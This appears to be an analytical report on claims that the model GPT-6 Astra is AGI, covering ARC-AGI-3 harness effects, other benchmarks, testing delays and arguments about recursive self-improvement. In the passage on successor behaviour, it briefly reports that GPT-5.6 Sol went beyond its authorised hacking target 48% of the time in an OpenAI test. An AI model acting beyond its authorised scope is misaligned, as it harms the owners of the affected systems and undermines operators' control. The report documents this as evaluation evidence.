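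*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some figures changed around the launch. According to Live Science, a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and the published page gave 99.9%. Astra got both scores, at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with a better one. It is harder to explain why OpenAI lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then restored the original figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attribute the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score.

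Outside testers got more mixed results. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. OpenAI had published almost the same index scores (61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol), although Live Science presents the outside scores as contradicting OpenAI's results.

A flat average can hide large changes in both directions. Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's own test was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. But Astra did worse than Sol at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. It also ranked lower on GDPval-AA, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That result is directly relevant to Brockman's claim, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work.

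### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is the outside test that featured most in the debate. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, built it from two-dimensional, turn-based games that the system under test has never seen. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The system gets no instructions, and after each action it receives only a text version of the new picture and the number of the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four things it must do:

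1. Explore, by trying actions to see what they change.
2. Build a model of the rules that can predict what will happen next.
3. Work out what the goal is.
4. Plan a route to the goal and correct it when something unexpected happens.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and tried about nine games per session. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. For example, if five players finish in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 70 actions, the baseline is 30, no matter how many others gave up.

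The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, a higher standard than a typical participant. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean each person solved every game they tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The score measures "relative human action efficiency", which compares the number of actions a system takes with the human baseline. A system that solves a game only after many random attempts has learned less from each action than a person would have, and a count of solved games would not show this. Models are not told how the test scores them.

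When the benchmark came out in March 2026, even the best models scored below 1%. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC tests, told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. The improvement came within six months:

| Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
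| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI had objected to the official harness five weeks before it released Astra. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, this time keeping the reasoning from one action to the next and using *compaction*, which summarises a long history, instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

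ARC Prize tested Astra both ways, on a separate "Semi-Private" set of games. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. The table gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
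|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The reasoning setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in that harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. All twelve runs together cost about $359,000. If each of the 500 human participants came for one session, their basic pay totaled about $57,500.

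ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies, because every model is tested under the same conditions. On that measure, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. If the changed settings had helped Sol as much on the Semi-Private games as on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%, so Astra's gain is very large in either harness.

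The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer choice for a comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves. It also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra has not done. Astra's 62.7% is nevertheless above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, though that estimate may refer to the public games, on which Sol also scored higher.

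With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, so the 96% and 99.9% that OpenAI advertises come from different runs. Astra's low action counts contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

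Astra also ran in a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run its own programs. In the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize does not compare these runs with its human results because the people tested had no such tools.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that saturation would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test this only in small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Drivers and doctors have to act without those guarantees. The warning is compatible with Chollet's advance statement, because a rapid rise in scores can be real progress and still leave most skills untested.

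### Astra and the other proposed tests

On 10 September, a week after the release, the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It began with Alan Turing's imitation game, the original Turing test. Some of the other tests need a body. In the Coffee Test, for example, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society also covered Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and named Waymo's crash studies among the established ways of testing abilities outside text.

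Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes how the Society separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI. That conclusion leaves open whether Astra would pass the missing tests.

The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. A newer model can plausibly still hold a convincing conversation, but testers could check this in days, so there is little reason to rely on the old result.

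Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics, and the Society was stricter about this proof. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model found it and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Adding the discovery to Astra's record would therefore combine the abilities of two systems.

Some analysts think the evidence is already sufficient. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls Astra a first stage of AGI. According to Diario TI, Forrester's three criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that it learns, and its programs for the maze game support the claim that it builds tools. But Forrester's analysts, Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, concede that Astra's learning is confined to a single session, its collaboration is unreliable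 and it needs close supervision.

Forrester also accuses independent critics of changing their criteria. Gary Marcus had criticised Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester objects that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then switched to his ten tasks with Brundage, several of which, Forrester says, look more like tests of superintelligence. This criticism is fair for tasks such as making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. However, Astra would not clearly do well under the older definition either. A tenth of its marks are for storing new long-term memories, and a system that can't learn beyond one session would lose most of those marks.

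### Images, driving, medicine and forecasting

OpenAI's launch figures partly cover two of the four task families in this report. For images, Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot, up from 76.9% for Sol. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on transcribing printed string quartets, compared with Sol's 0.19. These are specialised visual skills, and Astra's score of 27.5% on the counting questions from Su and colleagues is evidence against human-level vision as a whole.

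Astra scored 63.4% on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, almost 20 points above the doctors' 43.7%. OpenAI adjusted Astra's score for the length of its replies, so the gap is reliable only if the doctors' score was adjusted in the same way. The benchmark's standard grader is also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Even a fair comparison would cover only written replies, and in the trials with GPT-4o, good replies did not guarantee that people made better decisions.

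The launch tables have no row for driving or forecasting. The closest thing to evidence on forecasting is a statement from a customer, the trading firm Jane Street, which reported "a clear step forward" on its tests of trading intuition but gave no figures. ForecastBench would have been a better source, but a new system needs about ten days to reach even the preliminary leaderboard, so the AGI Society could not have had that result on 10 September.

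### New models arrive before old results

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, a year-long test would span about seven changes. The table assumes that this pace continues and that each test began on the day of Astra's release.

| Family | Test | Earliest result | Changes of lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
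| Image recognition | Fixed test set | September 2026 | 0 |
| Forecasting | ForecastBench's main leaderboard | October 2026 | 1 |
| Driving | Enough miles to judge the death rate | January 2028 | 10 |
| Medicine | Trial with two years of follow-up | November 2028 | 16 |

The last two dates are optimistic. To meet the driving date, Astra would have to control a fleet as large as Waymo's from the first day and cause no deaths. The medical date allows one month for enrolment and one month for analysis.

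Delay reduces the usefulness of a negative result more than that of a positive one. If Astra passed every test in 2028, Huang would have been right that AGI existed in 2026, even if nobody still used Astra. A failure would mean he had been wrong about Astra, but its successors might have passed in the meantime.

A regulator or a hospital has a different problem, because it needs to know about the version it is about to use. Evidence about a predecessor can carry over when testers have saved the original cases and can run the new version on them. The new version's failure rate can't exceed

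old failure rate + share of cases that only the new version fails

Suppose the old version failed in 4% of cases, and the new one handles 300 randomly chosen saved cases with no new failures. If new failures occurred in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After hours of testing instead of years, testers can therefore be 95% confident that new failures are rarer than 1%, which puts the new version's failure rate below about 5% if the 4% is accurate.

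This works for images and written medical notes, where the input stays the same whatever the system does. It works poorly for driving or conversations with patients, because the saved record doesn't contain what would have happened if the new version had braked earlier or asked a different question.

Testers also can't assume that a successor will keep its predecessor's strengths or behave the same way. Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than Sol at reasoning about long documents, but Astra scored 96.3% to Sol's 73.8% on OpenAI's own test of finding information in very long texts. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

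A model needs to be tested again when its harness changes, even if the model itself hasn't changed. At the low reasoning setting, replacing the Standard harness with the Provider Adapter raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 80 points. By comparison, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the best score by 55 points.

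## Whether slow testing would slow an AI that improves itself

Developers already replace models faster than the slowest tests can evaluate them. If an AI system developed the models, new versions might come even faster, or the slow tests might slow its progress. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

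### The argument, premise by premise

The case that slow testing would prevent a rapid explosion runs as follows:

1. A system that redesigns itself has to learn whether each change helped.
2. If it aims at general ability, it has to check many kinds of task.
3. Some kinds of task don't allow a quick check.
4. The system can't start the next change until it has checked the last one.

If all four premises are true, the loop can't run faster than its slowest check. The evidence from driving and medicine supports the premise about slow checks. The argument also depends on the premise about waiting, which is easy to overlook.

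In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the *generation time*. He illustrates its importance with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds.

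The table shows Solomonoff's model with a check added to every round. The waiting times come from ForecastBench's main leaderboard and the breast screening trial.

| Check after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years |
| One day | 4.0 years |
| 50 days | 5.4 years |
| Two years | 24 years |

Ten doublings at a steady two years each would take 20 years, so a two-year check in each round would cancel the acceleration. A 50-day check would barely matter at first, but it would soon take up most of each round. Even then, progress could be extremely fast. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, without any explosion in the mathematical sense.

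### Published arguments that come close

Max Daniel made a similar argument in an online exchange. He suggested that slow interactions with the real world might limit the feedback on some tasks, if skills learned in simulation don't transfer well to them.

François Chollet's version is more general. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but does not expect an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a formula for such a case. If training a model takes two necessary processes and their computing costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies of the two processes:

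1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

When both processes are at 1, *A* is 0.5. If AI improves the second without limit but can't improve the first, *A* rises only to 1. Efficiency doubles in a "growth spurt" and then stops rising. The same arithmetic applies to time if one process is design and the other is testing.

Chollet's point isn't specific to testing, however, and another bottleneck may come first. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion is that progress requires experiments that use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) describes two earlier self-improving programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko,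 that seemed to work well and then stalled. Hall attributes this to the difficulty of searching among ever more complex possibilities, which faster testing alone would not have removed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Brian Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that a project much better at learning would have to be better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". If so, each kind might need its own improvement and its own check. But Hanson's point was that this is too much work for a small project. A large one could run hundreds of checks side by side, so testing would take only as long as the slowest check.

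Tomasik uses these and other arguments to defend gradual progress, mostly without mentioning how long tests take. But he says that a self-improving AI, like an economy full of start-ups, might need a while to prove new concepts. He also doubts that engineers could make enough measurements in a short time to tune a "seed AI", a simple system meant to grow into a superintelligence. Both remarks are more about finding a good design than about waiting for outcomes.

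Tomasik thinks a better argument for an intelligence explosion is that digital minds could think much faster than people. This advantage helps least when outcomes take a long time to appear, because an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a doctor still has to wait two years for the results of a two-year follow-up.

### Testing only the skill that drives the loop

A self-improving system may not need to test itself on driving or medicine. For self-improvement to continue, each version only has to be better at AI research than the last.

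Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. They measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half as much computing. They define the strength of the feedback as the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. If this figure is above 1, progress speeds up by itself, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. This condition doesn't depend on broad capabilities, so progress could accelerate even if nobody had tested them.

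Progress on broad tasks accelerates only under a stricter condition, because better algorithms may help less and less with such tasks. Suppose that the feedback strength is 1.2, but that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. AI research would accelerate because 1.2 is above 1, but progress on broad tasks would not, because 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 is below 1. Tests therefore don't have to be broad for a system that only has to improve at AI research, but they plausibly do for a candidate general intelligence.

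Laboratories already have fast measures of research skill. Cunningham and colleagues report several from Anthropic and OpenAI:

- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- Models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.
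- Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

None of these measures requires testing on roads or on patients. The companies reported the figures themselves, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work range from about 4 times at Anthropic to between 1.4 and 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities.

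Properly testing a research idea often requires training a new model, so the whole loop can be slow even when scoring is quick. In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds for redesigning a harness, months for improving the main training run, and decades for replacing the machines that print computer chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where checking takes more. Slow checks may therefore affect which improvements a system makes as well as how fast it makes them.

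### One method for many tasks

A developer who does want broad ability may not have to improve each skill separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on recursive self-improvement, gives the example of DeepMind's Atari player, a single program design that learned dozens of games from screen pixels. Its developers did not need experts on each game, which he thinks counts against Hanson's picture of many separate improvements. He adds that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo overtook its rivals with few of the refinements they had accumulated.

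Tomasik agrees that a new general tool can make many specialised ones obsolete, but questions how much the Atari case shows. Few people had tried hard to build programs for most of those games. The 2015 player was below human level at Ms. Pac-Man, which Microsoft researchers beat in 2017 with a system built for that game. The 2015 player also scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of curiosity that encouraged exploration. Tomasik thinks AlphaGo could manage without outside help because Go is such a simple world, whereas real tasks may depend on other systems and large amounts of messy data.

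This exchange about improving a system also applies to testing one. DeepMind's method improved play on many Atari games at once, but its developers found that it failed at Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge by testing it on them. Those tests were quick. If a general method had a similar weakness in medicine, a quick test might miss it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a more recent defence of general methods, which distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both games. The Transformer, a network design first used for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. An AI that invented a better learning algorithm could therefore expect the algorithm to help with tasks the AI had never tried.

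The same article proposes a way to develop such an algorithm without testing everything:

1. Improve the algorithm on some digital tasks.
2. Test whether it also works on very different digital tasks and on a few real ones.
3. Repeat until it transfers well.

This is a good answer to the claim that every round needs a complete set of slow tests. It relies on a few tasks to predict the rest, and nobody has measured how well quick language tests predict driving or clinical results. But these predictions can be less accurate than a test of AGI would require. A developer choosing between two algorithms only needs to know which one learns better, and an occasional wrong choice wastes a round but doesn't stop the process. A claim of human-level ability requires knowing how well the trained system performs in each family of tasks.

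### Simulation and recorded experience

Simulation could shorten the wait further. Forethought expects AI systems to build virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that use AI. For real data, the article suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras. Four months of recordings would give an AI more than 300 years of experience in that job.

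Those recordings would show what doctors do, but not how patients recruited during the four months were doing two years later. An AI could learn immediately from the many long-term outcomes in existing medical records, but these are the results of human decisions. When the AI recommends something that doctors rarely did, the records contain few similar cases, so the simulation has to predict the outcome. Developers can check the simulation against past cases, but its predictions are least reliable for treatments unlike any in those cases. Those are also the treatments on which a superhuman doctor would differ most from a human one.

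The premise about slow checks is therefore too strong if it means that every round needs new long-term outcomes, but it still holds for establishing that a new kind of decision works. Forethought also expects some delay, estimating that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion in AI research. That estimate is a guess, and it covers learning the work, not proving that the results are as good as a person's over many years.

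### How strong the loop was in 2026

Even a loop with instant tests accelerates only if each improvement helps enough with the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this from three quantities:

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the return to research: the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which makes *a* equal to 1.
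- *b* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They use 6.5.

So *b* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra index point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

To compare this with experience, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is accurate, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold (1.15^16 ≈ 9.4). Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate. Engineering is also only part of research.

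The average may hide a recent increase, though. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20%, the last eight would account for a 3.3-fold gain, or about 16% per point, which is just above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues also believe the return has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That increase in use doesn't show how much better the research became.

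This evidence concerns the strength of the feedback, and the calculation includes no testing time, so the evidence neither supports nor refutes any of the four premises. By this estimate, the feedback appeared too weak for AI progress to have become self-sustaining yet, so slow testing isn't needed to explain why it hadn't.

### Improving before the results arrive

The premise that development must wait for testing is the weakest of the four, because a developer, human or artificial, does not have to stop work while a long trial runs. In Solomonoff's model, ten doublings take 24 years if each version must finish a two-year trial before work on the next begins. If work continues during the trials, the tenth version is ready after four years and its trial ends after six.

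Moving ahead before long trials finish is risky. At the four-year mark, only the first of the ten versions has completed its trial. If each of the nine later changes had an independent 10% chance of causing harm that only a long trial could reveal, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Later versions could inherit the fault. A cautious developer might wait for the results, and a regulator might require it, but the delay would then come from a decision about risk.

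Slow testing can thus delay confirmation by years without delaying improvement. Detection of an explosion can likewise come late without slowing the explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that grow from one development cycle to the next. This can begin before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can have other causes, such as more computing. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, because later changes in the loop could reverse the trend. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

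Confirming an improvement can also take longer as a system gets better, because its failures become rarer. Ruling out a death rate as high as that of human drivers takes about 275 million miles without a death. If an AI had already made a driving system ten times safer than human drivers and then redesigned it, showing that the new version was safer than the old one would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. At Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, that would take about 13 years.
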